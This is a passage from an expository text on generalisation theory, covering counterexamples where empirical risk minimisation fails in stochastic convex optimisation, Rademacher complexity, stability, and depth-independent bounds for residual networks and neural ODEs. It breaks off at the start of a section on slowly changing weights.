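For p above 2, the rate n^(-1/p) is the best possible for the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions from the p-dimensional cube [0,1]^p to [0,1]. Here the parameter θ is the function itself, the prediction is θ(x), and the distance between inputs is the largest coordinate difference. Some learning methods use sets of this kind. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) classify points in a general metric space with Lipschitz functions and interpret the inverse of the Lipschitz constant as the margin between the classes.

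Let the inputs be uniform on the cube and every target 0, so that the loss is θ(x). After seeing the data, choose θ(x) to be the distance from x to the nearest training input. This function is 1-Lipschitz and its training loss is zero. Its risk is the average distance from a new input to the nearest training input. The points within r of a given training input fill a volume of at most (2r)^p, so a new input is farther than r from all n of them with probability at least 1 − n(2r)^p. Integrating this from r = 0 to r = ½ n^(-1/p), where it reaches zero, gives

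risk of θ ≥ (p / (2(p+1))) n^(-1/p).

The inequality holds for every possible training set. For p = 10, the gap is at least 0.18 with 10,000 examples and at least 0.11 with a million. Chen and Shin point out that the largest gap over all 1-Lipschitz functions is the *Wasserstein distance* between the sample and the true distribution. This is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In high dimension, most of the cube is far from every sample point, so this distance shrinks slowly.

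Other sets with the same exponent can have much smaller gaps. For example, let Θ be an ellipsoid in a Hilbert space with semi-axes k^(-1/4) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, which has p = 4. Let the inputs x be vectors of length at most 1, let the prediction be the inner product of θ and x, and let the loss be 1 minus the prediction. Chaining gives a bound of n^(-1/4), ignoring constants, which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest gap is at most the distance between the average training input and the population mean, and this distance has expected value at most 1/√n, or 0.01.

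Dudley's integral overestimates the gap in such cases because it adds up the largest link at each level, and these links may belong to different θ. Talagrand's *generic chaining* instead takes the largest total over θ. According to Chen and Shin, it is exact up to constants for Gaussian processes, but its bound is harder to compute than an entropy integral.

Learning can also be faster than the rate for the largest gap suggests. Adcock, Maier and Parhi (2026), in *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning*, study how well any method can estimate an unknown bounded Lipschitz map from n noisy input–output pairs. On a d-dimensional cube, the best possible error is of order n^(-1/(2+d)). This has the same form as the single-scale rate, but it applies to the distance between the estimated and true maps, not to a generalisation gap. For squared loss, the excess risk is the square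 of the root-mean-square distance, so it can shrink like n^(-2/(2+d)). For d = 10 and a million examples, n^(-2/(2+d)) is 0.1, while n^(-1/10), the rate for the largest gap, is about 0.25.

Adcock and colleagues prove that when the inputs are functions that vary in infinitely many directions, the best possible error shrinks more slowly than any power of n. Assuming the unknown map is smoother than Lipschitz improves at most the constants. The largest gap also shrinks more slowly than any power of n, because the Lipschitz functions of infinitely many variables include those of the first p variables for every p.

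## What happens when the parameter set cannot be covered?

The proofs so far use a loss that is Lipschitz in the parameter and a parameter set with finite covers. Without finite covers, the Lipschitz condition does not guarantee a small gap, even if the loss is also convex. But for some losses on the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has no finite cover at any radius below 1, the largest gap is still of order n^(-1/2). So for a Lipschitz loss, finite covering numbers are sufficient for the gap to shrink but not necessary. In convex problems, some training methods find good parameters even when the largest gap never shrinks.

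### A convex Lipschitz loss whose gap never shrinks

In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gave the standard counterexample. Θ is the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, so a parameter w has coordinates w₁, w₂, … whose squares add up to at most 1. An example z is an infinite sequence of fair coin flips z[1], z[2], …, each 0 or 1. The loss erases every coordinate whose flip is 0 and takes the length of what remains:

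ℓ(w, z) = ( z[1] w₁² + z[2] w₂² + … )^(1/2).

This loss lies in [0,1]. It is convex in w because erasing coordinates is a linear map, and the length of a linear function of w is convex in w. It is also 1-Lipschitz because, by the triangle inequality, the losses of w and w′ differ by at most the length of w − w′ after the erasure, and erasing coordinates never makes a vector longer. The best parameter is w = 0, with risk 0.

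The n training examples all erase a given coordinate with probability 2^(-n). There are infinitely many coordinates and they are erased independently, so with probability 1 there is a coordinate j that every training example erases. The unit vector eⱼ along that coordinate has zero training loss, so it is an empirical risk minimiser. A new example keeps coordinate j with probability 1/2, so the risk of eⱼ is 1/2 for every n.

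Other parameters have higher risk. With probability 1, the training examples miss infinitely many coordinates. If w equals 1/√k on k of these coordinates and zero elsewhere, the training loss is still zero. A new example keeps about half of the k coordinates, so the risk approaches √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 as k grows. No parameter has a higher risk, because the mean length of the kept part of w is at most the square root of its mean squared length, and that mean square is ‖w‖²/2 ≤ 1/2.

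The single-scale bound still holds in this example, but it is useless because finite covers exist only at radii ε of 1 or more. At those radii the rounding term 2Lε is at least 2, while the gap can never exceed 1.

One might object that training could simply return w = 0, which also has zero training loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a small term to the loss,

0.01 × ( (w₁ − 1)²/2 + (w₂ − 1)²/4 + (w₃ − 1)²/8 + … ).

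The loss is now strictly convex, so it has a unique empirical risk minimiser w, and its Lipschitz constant stays below 1.03. If w had length less than 1, we could move one of its unseen coordinates slightly towards 1 without leaving the ball. This would lower the added term and leave the rest of the training loss unchanged, so w would not be the minimiser. Hence w has length exactly 1. Since a length of at most 1 is never smaller than its square, the risk of w is at least ‖w‖²/2 = 1/2, while the risk of the zero vector is 0.01.

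### How large must the dimension be?

Real models have finitely many parameters, so we need to know how many dimensions this failure takes. With d = 2^n coordinates, the probability that all n examples erase at least one coordinate in common is above 63%, by the same calculation as for the 1,024 coin-flipping predictors. That is 1,024 dimensions for ten examples. With a million parameters, the construction produces a failure only up to about 20 examples.

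*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduces the dimension from 2^n to 6n. A ball in d dimensions has only d orthogonal directions, but it contains at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors with pairwise inner products of at most 1/2. In Feldman's construction, each example selects a random subset of these vectors, including each one with probability 1/2. The loss at w is the largest inner product of w with a selected vector, or 1/2 if that is larger. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz because it is a maximum of convex 1-Lipschitz functions.

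At each special vector, the loss is 1 if the example selects that vector and 1/2 if it does not. If n ≤ d/6, then with probability above 1/2 there is a special vector that no training example selects. Its training loss is 1/2, the lowest possible value, and its risk is 3/4. The origin has a risk of 1/2, so its excess risk over the origin is 1/4.

Both constructions need about 2^n separate directions to make n examples insufficient. The number of examples must therefore exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of well-separated points in Θ. This logarithm is a form of metric entropy, so it is proportional to d in a d-dimensional ball.

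Feldman's theorem shows that some empirical risk minimiser fails, but the origin is also a minimiser and has the lowest possible risk. He left open whether the only minimiser could be a bad one in a dimension proportional to n. Burla and Livni (2026) proved that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every n, they construct a convex, 1-Lipschitz loss in 6n dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, every parameter whose training loss is within order n^(-3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

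Burla and Livni explain why it is not enough to add a random linear term to Feldman's loss so that the origin no longer minimises the training loss. The average of random linear terms is close to its expected value in all directions at once, so it cannot favour the one direction that this particular sample missed. Burla and Livni instead split the parameter into two parts. A linear term pushes one part towards a record of which examples are in the sample. A convex penalty links each possible record to a direction that the corresponding sample misses, and pulls the other part in that direction.

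| Construction | Dimension for n examples | Parameters that fail | Excess risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, erased coordinates | 2^n | one empirical risk minimiser | 1/2 | above 0.63 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, with the added term | infinite | the only minimiser | at least 0.49 | 1 |
| Feldman | 6n | one minimiser | 1/4 | above 1/2 |
| Burla and Livni | 6n | all parameters within order n^(-3/2) of the lowest training loss | a constant | at least 1/2 |

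These are worst cases, with losses chosen to cause the failure, but they show that no theorem based only on convexity and a Lipschitz constant can guarantee that empirical risk minimisation works when n is below d/6.

For convex losses, empirical risk minimisation needs fewer examples than uniform convergence. Feldman shows that, in d dimensions, it takes on the order of d/ε² examples to bring the gap between training loss and expected loss to at most ε for every parameter. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proves that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for every empirical risk minimiser to have excess risk of order ε. With a million parameters and ε = 0.01, uniform convergence needs about 10 billion examples and empirical risk minimisation about 100 million, ignoring constants and the logarithmic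 factor.

The proof still uses a cover of the ball, but it compares the loss with its tangent at the best parameter. The difference is never negative because the loss is convex. It takes about 1/ε flips to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one that does so with probability 2ε, but about 1/ε² flips to tell 1/2 − ε from 1/2 + ε.

Feldman also gives a case where the cover exists but the Lipschitz condition fails. Feldman places m points evenly on the unit circle, and each training example selects a random half of them. The loss is zero on most of the disc and rises to 1 in a thin region next to each selected point. If m is much larger than 2^n, the n training examples probably all miss some point, which then has zero training loss and a risk of 1/2. The disc has only two dimensions, but the slope of the loss grows like m², so no Lipschitz constant holds for all m.

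### A linear model on the same ball

Now keep the unit ball as Θ, but use the linear loss 1 − ⟨w, x⟩ from the ellipsoid example in the previous section, again with inputs of length at most 1. This loss is also convex and 1-Lipschitz in w. Write x̄ for the average training input and μ for the expected input. Then

R(w) − Rₙ(w) = ⟨w, x̄ − μ⟩.

The largest absolute value over the ball is exactly ‖x̄ − μ‖, attained by the unit vector in the direction of x̄ − μ. Expanding the square gives

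E‖x̄ − μ‖² = ( E‖x₁ − μ‖² + … + E‖xₙ − μ‖² ) / n² ≤ 1/n,

because the cross terms are inner products of independent vectors with mean zero, so their expected values are zero. Hence E G ≤ 1/√n, the same bound as for the ellipsoid. If the inputs are equally likely to be any of a very large number of orthogonal unit vectors, E‖x̄ − μ‖² is almost exactly 1/n, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

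The two losses have the same parameter set and the same Lipschitz constant, but they differ in the set of values they take on the training examples. The gap depends only on these values once we fix the sample and introduce random signs, as in symmetrisation.

For the linear model, each w gives a list of n predictions ⟨w, x₁⟩, …, ⟨w, xₙ⟩. If we measure the distance between two lists by their root-mean-square difference, the lists form an ellipsoid whose squared semi-axes add up to the average of ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most 1. So the k-th longest semi-axis is at most 1/√k, and the metric entropy of the predictions grows no faster than ε^(-2), however many dimensions w has.

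For the erased-coordinate loss, the vector eⱼ gives the list z₁[j], …, zₙ[j] of zeros and ones. With probability 1, every one of the 2^n possible lists occurs for some j. Lists in the same ball of radius 1/4 differ in at most a quarter of their places, so each ball contains at most 2^(0.82n) lists. A cover therefore needs at least 2^(0.18n) balls. The metric entropy is then proportional to n, so √(entropy/n) does not shrink as n grows.

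### Rademacher complexity for Hilbert-space balls

Rademacher complexity, the average ability of the losses to match random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, measures this directly without a cover. For the linear predictions, it is

E‖σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ‖ / n ≤ √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²) / n ≤ 1/√n,

by the same cancellation of cross terms. For the erased-coordinate loss, there is a coordinate that the examples keep exactly where the sign is +1, and another that they keep exactly where it is −1. At least one sign makes up half of the sample or more, so the complexity is at least 1/2 for every n.

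To get from predictions to losses, we use *Talagrand's contraction lemma*. It concerns the version of Rademacher complexity without the absolute value. If the loss on each example is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, replacing the predictions by the losses does not increase this complexity. To prove this, average over σ₁ alone and collect all the other terms in a(θ). The result is half the largest value, over pairs θ and θ′, of

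a(θ) + a(θ′) + ℓ(θ, z₁) − ℓ(θ′, z₁).

The difference in losses is at most the absolute difference in predictions on x₁. Swapping θ and θ′ leaves a(θ) + a(θ′) unchanged, so we can choose the order that makes the difference in predictions nonnegative and drop the absolute value. This gives the same expression with the prediction on x₁ in place of the loss, and we can repeat the step for each of the other examples.

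This gives a better bound for the running example than any of the covers did. Let Θ contain all functions on [0,1] with L2 norm at most 1, which includes every function with values in [−1,1], however steep. This set has no finite cover at small radii, but the inputs have values in [−1,1], so their L2 norm is at most 1. Symmetrisation contributes a factor of 2, and contraction and the formula above give

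E [ largest value of R(θ) − Rₙ(θ) ] ≤ 2/√n.

For 10,000 examples this is 0.02. Adding the same bound for Rₙ(θ) − R(θ) and the expected gap at θ = 0 bounds the absolute gap by 4.5/√n, or 0.045. The chained bound for functions with slopes up to 1 was 0.110. The covering proof needed the limit on the slope, but the result holds without it.

Bounds for *kernel methods*, which fit a function from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, work in the same way. The function k(·, x) replaces the input vector and has length √k(x, x). If θ has norm at most B, the Rademacher complexity is at most B/√n times the largest value of √k(x, x). For the Gaussian kernel k(x, x) = 1, so the bound is B/√n whatever the dimension of x. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that, for losses that are L-Lipschitz in the inner product and inputs of length at most M, the generalisation gap is with high probability of order BML/√n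 uniformly over the ball of radius B.

A linear model can fail to generalise if its parameters and inputs are bounded in the wrong norms. Suppose the parameter θ can be any function with values in [−1,1], and each input is a very narrow spike of area 1 at a random place, so that the prediction is roughly the value of θ there. A function that equals 1 on the training spikes and −1 elsewhere predicts 1 on the training data and −1 on almost all new inputs. These inputs have bounded L1 norm but very large L2 norm. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) prove the finite-dimensional counterpart in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*. If w can be any vector in [−1,1]^d and the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the sup norm, every algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case, even for linear losses.

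The counterexamples also fall outside ordinary prediction problems. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues cite the classical result that, for classification and regression, some method learns under every distribution if and only if uniform convergence holds. Their 2009 paper explains why convex prediction problems rarely behave like the erased-coordinate example. For the loss to be convex in w for both positive and negative labels, the prediction must essentially be linear in w, and bounded linear models in a Hilbert space have uniform convergence.

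### Algorithmic stability

A guarantee for one training method does not have to cover the parameters that the method never returns. A method is *uniformly stable* with constant γ if replacing any one training example changes the loss of the returned model by at most γ on every possible example. For such a method,

| E [ R(θ†) − Rₙ(θ†) ] | ≤ γ,

where θ† is the returned parameter. To prove this, replace zᵢ by a fresh example and retrain. The new model has never seen zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ equals the expected risk of the original model. The original model's loss on zᵢ differs from this by at most γ. Averaging over i turns the original model's losses into its empirical risk. The proof does not use the size of Θ at all.

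Regularisation makes convex problems stable. Suppose the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in w, and Θ is a ball of radius B in a Hilbert space. Let u minimise

H(w) = Rₙ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

and let v minimise the same function H′ after one example has changed from zᵢ to zᵢ′. The added term makes H and H′ *λ-strongly convex*, which means that they curve upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖². Moving a distance r away from the minimiser therefore raises either function by at least λr²/2. With r = ‖u − v‖, this gives

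λr² ≤ [H(v) − H(u)] + [H′(u) − H′(v)].

On the right, the regularisation terms and the unchanged examples cancel, leaving 1/n times the change in the loss on zᵢ between u and v, plus the same for zᵢ′. This is at most 2Lr/n, so r ≤ 2L/(λn), and the method is uniformly stable with γ = 2L²/(λn). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use only one of the two brackets and get 4L²/(λn).

Let w* be the best parameter in Θ. Since u minimises H, its training loss is at most Rₙ(w*) + (λ/2)B². Together with stability this gives

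E R(u) ≤ R(w*) + λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn).

With λ = 2L/(B√n), the expected excess risk is at most 2LB/√n. For L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.02 in any number of dimensions.

In the erased-coordinate example, the regularised minimiser is w = 0, which is the best parameter. With the small added term, unregularised training moves the unseen coordinates until w reaches the edge of the ball, because no other term in the empirical risk depends on them. With regularisation at λ = 0.02, an unseen coordinate j of the minimiser is only about 2^(-j), and the first unseen coordinate typically has j of order 2^n. But regularisation does not change the largest gap between the risk and the empirical risk over Θ, because it adds the same term to both.

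Regularisation therefore does not work here by restricting Θ to a smaller set, since the gap fails to converge uniformly even on a ball of tiny radius r. A fixed limit r on the norm cannot replace λ either. The full version of the 2009 loss measures the length of w − x after the erasure, where x is a second part of the example. If x is always 0, r must shrink to zero, and if x is always the first unit vector, r must approach 1, so no single r works for both. Feldman shows that an ℓ1 penalty, which is convex but not strongly convex, does not help in general.

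*Stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the parameter using one example at a time, also works. Start at w₁ = 0. At step t, move from wₜ by −ηgₜ, where gₜ is a gradient of the loss on zₜ (or a subgradient, if the loss has a kink there), and return to the nearest point of Θ if the step leaves it. Then

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η²L².

By convexity, the inner product is at least ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) − ℓ(w*, zₜ). Summing over the n steps shows that the average of these differences is at most B²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2, which equals LB/√n when η = B/(L√n). Since wₜ depends only on earlier examples, the expected value of ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) is the expected risk of wₜ. By convexity, the average of w₁, …, wₙ therefore has an expected excess risk of at most LB/√n. When L = B = 1, 10,000 examples are enough to bring the expected excess risk to at most 0.01, compared with on the order of 100 million for arbitrary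 empirical risk minimisers in a million dimensions.

These guarantees concern expected values. The excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality turns the 0.02 for regularised training into a bound of 0.4 that holds with probability 95%. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) gives the classical high-probability bound for stable methods as order γ√n, which does not shrink when γ is 1/√n, and improves it to order √γ. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) improves it further to γ log(n) log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n), up to a constant. For regularised training, this gives an excess risk of order log(n/δ)/√n, which matches the conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues up to logarithms.

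Stability also depends on how long training runs. Burla and Livni quote a result that full-batch gradient descent with step size η and T steps has an expected gap of at most order η√T + ηT/n. With η = n^(-3/2) and T = n², both terms and the optimisation error are of order n^(-1/2). But in their worst-case problems, gradient descent has a constant excess risk once ηT reaches order n^(3/2), because it then comes too close to the bad minimiser. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these settings give ηT = 100, and the failure begins when ηT is around a million.

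The 2026 losses are strongly convex, but only with λ = n^(-3/2), so the stability constant 2L²/(λn) is of order √n and gives no guarantee. The bound above requires regularisation with λ of order n^(-1/2). Burla and Livni leave open whether, for some tolerance between n^(-3/2) and n^(-1/2), all parameters with training loss within that tolerance of the minimum can fail. At a tolerance of order n^(-1/2), the regularised solution always falls within the tolerance and has low risk.

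### Without convexity, no method works for every problem

Stability and gradient descent rely on convexity, and without it a Lipschitz loss on the Hilbert ball can make every method fail. One such loss equals 1/2 except in N non-overlapping dips of depth 1/2 and slope 1, centred at orthogonal unit vectors e₁, …, e_N. For each example, a separate fair coin flip switches each dip on or off, except for one secret dip that is always on. The loss is 1-Lipschitz, and its lowest risk is zero, at the centre of the secret dip. The centres of the other dips have a risk of 1/4.

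After n examples, about N/2^n of the ordinary dips have also been on every time. No method can tell these from the secret one using the data, so if N is much larger than 2^n, any method will almost certainly miss the secret dip. A method that misses it has excess risk of at least 1/4. In an infinite-dimensional ball, N can be as large as we like, so no sample size is enough for all such problems.

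For 1-Lipschitz, possibly nonconvex losses on the d-dimensional unit ball, Cheng and colleagues show that uniform convergence, empirical risk minimisation and the best possible algorithm all need on the order of d/ε² examples. A neural network's training loss is generally not convex in its weights, so a guarantee for infinitely many weights needs a further restriction on the weights or the loss.

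## What does the argument give for networks whose weights are a function of depth?

For these networks, the covering argument gives a generalisation bound that does not grow with depth. Marion proves it by limiting both the size of the weights and how fast they change from layer to layer. For his model, the limit on size alone is enough. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the size of the weights.

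### From layers to a differential equation

A *residual network* changes a vector of d numbers, its state, in D steps. It starts from H₀ = x and computes

Hₖ₊₁ = Hₖ + (1/D) Wₖ₊₁ φ(Hₖ) for k = 0, …, D − 1.

Each Wₖ is a d × d weight matrix, φ is an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, and the output is H_D. If we read k/D as a time, each step has length 1/D. When the matrices vary smoothly with k, the network is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, for the differential equation

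dH/dt = W(t) φ(H(t)), H(0) = x,

and its output approaches H(1) as D grows. A model that predicts by solving such an equation is a *neural ordinary differential equation*, or neural ODE. The original neural ODEs of 2018 kept W constant in time. A residual network has a different matrix in every layer, so its limit needs a W that depends on t.

The factor 1/D keeps the output bounded as D grows. If d = 1, W = 1 and φ(h) = h, an input of 1 gives (1 + 1/D)^D, which approaches 2.72. Without the factor, the output is 2^D. Most residual networks in practice omit the factor, though Marion cites preliminary experiments in which including it does not hurt performance.

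### The model and its parameter set

Marion proves his theorem for a larger class of equations,

dH/dt = θ₁(t) f₁(H(t)) + … + θₘ(t) fₘ(H(t)), H(0) = x, F_θ(x) = H(1).

The functions f₁, …, fₘ are fixed and K_f-Lipschitz, and θ₁, …, θₘ are learned. The set Θ contains all θ for which |θ₁(t)| + … + |θₘ(t)| is at most R at every time t and each θᵢ is K-Lipschitz in t. As in the covering estimate, ‖θ − θ′‖ is the largest value of |θ₁(t) − θ′₁(t)| + … + |θₘ(t) − θ′ₘ(t)| over all times t. A neural ODE with a d × d matrix has m = d², with one function θᵢ for each matrix entry.

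The class also includes equations from outside machine learning. Marion's example is the predator–prey model, where θ consists of the birth, death and hunting rates. Strictly, its velocity contains the product of the two populations, which is not Lipschitz on the whole plane. Changing the fᵢ outside the range the populations can reach by time 1 fixes this.

The velocity is linear in θ(t), but the output is not. For example, if dH/dt = θ(t)H, the output is x times the exponential of ∫₀¹ θ(t) dt.

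### Why the output is Lipschitz in the weights

The proof uses *Grönwall's inequality*. If a continuous function u satisfies u(t) ≤ a + c ∫₀ᵗ u(s) ds for all t in [0,1], with a, c ≥ 0, then u(t) ≤ a exp(ct). Let v(t) be the right-hand side of the assumed inequality. Its derivative is c u(t) ≤ c v(t), so v(t) exp(−ct) never increases. Its value at t = 0 is a, so u(t) ≤ v(t) ≤ a exp(ct).

Let M be the largest length of any fᵢ(x) over the allowed inputs. Let H and H′ be the solutions for θ and θ′ with the same input x. Marion's proof has five steps.

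1. The state cannot move far. Splitting fᵢ(H(s)) into fᵢ(x) and the difference fᵢ(H(s)) − fᵢ(x) gives

   ‖H(t) − x‖ ≤ MR + K_f R ∫₀ᵗ ‖H(s) − x‖ ds,

   so Grönwall's inequality gives ‖H(t) − x‖ ≤ MR exp(K_f R).

2. Each fᵢ therefore stays bounded along the solution:

   ‖fᵢ(H(t))‖ ≤ C, where C = M + K_f MR exp(K_f R).

3. The difference H(t) − H′(t) is the integral of two sums. One contains the terms (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) fᵢ(H), and its integral is at most C‖θ − θ′‖. The other contains the terms θ′ᵢ (fᵢ(H) − fᵢ(H′)), and its integral is at most K_f R ∫₀ᵗ ‖H(s) − H′(s)‖ ds.

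4. A further use of Grönwall's inequality gives ‖F_θ(x) − F_θ′(x)‖ ≤ C exp(K_f R) ‖θ − θ′‖.

5. If K_f R exp(K_f R) ≥ 1, then C ≤ 2MK_f R exp(K_f R), and the Lipschitz constant is at most

   2MK_f R exp(2K_f R).

One factor exp(K_f R) allows for the growth of the state, and the other for the growth of the distance between the two solutions.

Marion's proof assumes K_f ≥ 1 and R ≥ 1 because of Step 5. His proposition does not list this assumption, but the proposition is false without some condition of this kind. For example, let m = 1 and f(h) = 1, so that the output is x + ∫₀¹ θ(t) dt and the Lipschitz constant is 1. With K_f = 0.1 and R = 1, the formula gives 0.24, which is too small. We can always fix this by replacing a K_f or R below 1 with 1.

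The exponent 2K_f R is twice as large as necessary. Marion does not give the sharper version, but it takes only a few lines. If u(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ (a(s) + c u(s)) ds, the argument for Grönwall's inequality gives u(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ a(s) exp(c(t − s)) ds. Applied to step 1, this yields ‖fᵢ(H(s))‖ ≤ M exp(K_f Rs). Applied to step 3, it yields

‖F_θ(x) − F_θ′(x)‖ ≤ M exp(K_f R) ∫₀¹ ( |θ₁(s) − θ′₁(s)| + … + |θₘ(s) − θ′ₘ(s)| ) ds.

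A change in the weights at time s acts on a state that has grown for a time s, and the resulting error grows for the remaining time 1 − s. Together these give a single factor exp(K_f R). The inequality holds without a lower limit on K_f or R, and the example f(h) = K_f h shows that the constant cannot be smaller. With K_f = M = 1 and R = 5, the constant is 148, while Marion's formula gives about 220,000.

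### The theorem and its three terms

Suppose that inputs have length at most X, targets have length at most Y, and the loss is A-Lipschitz in the prediction and zero when the prediction is exact. Marion combines the Lipschitz step with his covering estimate and a single cover of radius n^(-1/2). For n ≥ 9 max(1, 1/(mR)²), with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of the empirical risk minimiser is at most

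B √((m+1) log(mRn)/n) + B m√K / n^(1/4) + B √(log(1/δ)/n),

where B = 6AK_f exp(K_f R) (X + MR exp(K_f R) + Y).

- The term with m + 1 pays for the starting values of the m functions, and it also absorbs the cost of rounding θ to a centre.
- The term with √K pays for the changes of the functions over time, the up-or-down choices of the zigzag paths. It vanishes if the weights are constant in time. Chaining improves its rate to n^(-1/2).
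- The term with δ pays for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

The input dimension d does not appear in the square roots, but a full weight matrix has m = d², so the term with √K grows like d².

Marion's upper limit on the loss is b = A(X + MR exp(K_f R) + Y), so B is 6K_f exp(K_f R) times b. For K_f = 1, this factor is about 16 at R = 1 and 890 at R = 5. The sharper Lipschitz constant removes the factor, because the loss is Lipschitz in θ with constant AM exp(K_f R), which is at most b/R. However, b itself still grows with R.

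### Residual networks of any depth

To cover residual networks, one could bound the distance between the network and its differential equation and then use the theorem above. This would add an error of order 1/D. Marion instead repeats the proof for finite D. Assume that φ is 1-Lipschitz with φ(0) = 0, as ReLU is, and that the absolute entries of each Wₖ add up to at most R. If eₖ is the distance between the states of two networks after k layers, then

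eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + R/D) eₖ + (X exp(R)/D) ‖W − W′‖.

Over D layers the factors 1 + R/D multiply to at most exp(R), however large D is.

The cover needs a limit on the change between layers. Marion requires every entry of Wₖ₊₁ to differ from the same entry of Wₖ by at most K/D. Joining the D values of an entry by straight lines gives a function of time with slope at most K, and the distance between two networks equals the distance between their functions. The covering estimate for Lipschitz functions therefore applies, up to a constant factor in the radius. The bound on the gap is

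B(d+1) √(log(Rdn)/n) + B d²√K / n^(1/4) + B √(log(1/δ)/n),

now with B = 6√2 A max(exp(R)/R, 1) (X exp(R) + Y). The depth does not appear.

The dependence on depth returns, however, if the weights start as independent random numbers, which is standard practice. With d = 30, D = 1,000 and entries of standard deviation 1/√30 (about 0.18), the same entry typically differs by 0.26 between neighbouring layers, a slope of 258. At depth 2,000 the slope is 516. So K grows in proportion to D, and the bound contains a factor √D.

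Marion avoids this by drawing each entry from a smooth random function of k/D. With his correlation length of 0.1, the typical slope is 1.8 at every depth. He cites a result that training preserves this property, so K stays independent of D for the trained network too.

### Comparison with bounds based on matrix norms

Earlier bounds for deep networks require limits on the norms of the weight matrices but not on how much the matrices change between layers. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, and the *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

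Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bound the error rate of a classifier in terms of its *margins*. The margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. For any γ > 0, the error rate is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term proportional to

(product of the spectral norms) × (sum over layers of (‖Aₖ − Mₖ‖ / spectral norm of Aₖ)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√n).

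Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, and each Mₖ is a reference matrix fixed in advance. For residual networks, Bartlett and colleagues suggest taking Mₖ to be the identity. The width enters the bound only through a logarithm.

Marion applies this theorem with Aₖ = I + Wₖ/D. The product is at most exp(R). For D ≥ 2R, each term of the sum is at most (2R/D)^(2/3), so the second factor is at most 2R√D. The bound therefore grows like √D, but it has the rate n^(-1/2) and does not require the limit K.

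The theorem does not directly apply to the residual network, because it covers layers that apply an activation to the whole state, while the identity part of a residual layer skips the activation. The method of Bartlett and colleagues still works. They cover the possible outputs of one layer at a time and add up the errors. In the residual network, each of the D layers may contribute an error of ε/D, up to a factor depending on R. The output of Wₖφ(Hₖ)/D is also of order 1/D, so each layer's metric entropy is of order ε^(-2), whatever D is. The total entropy is of order D/ε², which again gives √D.

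For feed-forward ReLU networks, which have no identity part, the standard proof removes one layer at a time and picks up a factor of 2 for each, so the bound for D layers contains 2^D. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, take the logarithm of an expected exponential before removing the layers. The logarithm turns the factor 2^D into a term D log 2, and the final bound contains √D instead of 2^D.

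They also remove the dependence on depth entirely when the product Π of the Frobenius norms is bounded and the product of the spectral norms is not much smaller. In a very deep network of this kind, some early layer must have nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms, so it is close to a rank-one matrix and passes on essentially a single number. The remaining layers then act as a Lipschitz function of one variable, and the bound no longer depends on how many of them there are.

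Golowich and colleagues call the condition on the products "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, the product over D layers is 2^D. Marion notes that residual networks violate the condition badly because their layers are close to the identity, which has Frobenius norm √d. For d = 30 and D = 1,000, the product is about 10^739.

| Bound | Network | Limits on the weights | Depth | Width | Rate |
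|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marion | residual, factor 1/D | sum of absolute entries, change between layers | none | d²√K | n^(-1/4), or n^(-1/2) with chaining |
| Bartlett and colleagues, adapted to the same network | residual, factor 1/D | sum of absolute entries | √D | logarithmic | n^(-1/2) |
| Golowich and colleagues | feed-forward | Frobenius norms | √D | none | n^(-1/2) |
| Golowich and colleagues | feed-forward | products of Frobenius and spectral norms | none | none | n^(-1/4) |

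Part of the width dependence in Marion's bound comes from his choice of norm. The inequality for eₖ₊₁ holds with the spectral norm of each Wₖ, which never exceeds the sum of the absolute entries and can be much smaller. For a 30 × 30 matrix of independent entries with standard deviation 1/√30, the sum is about 131 and the spectral norm about 2. Measuring distance in the spectral norm also allows a coarser cover, with radius ε/d per entry instead of ε/d². The term d²√K then becomes d^(3/2)√K.

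### Do the weights have to change slowly?

The sharper Lipschitz inequality holds in the L1 norm over time, which, as noted earlier, admits weights that jump.

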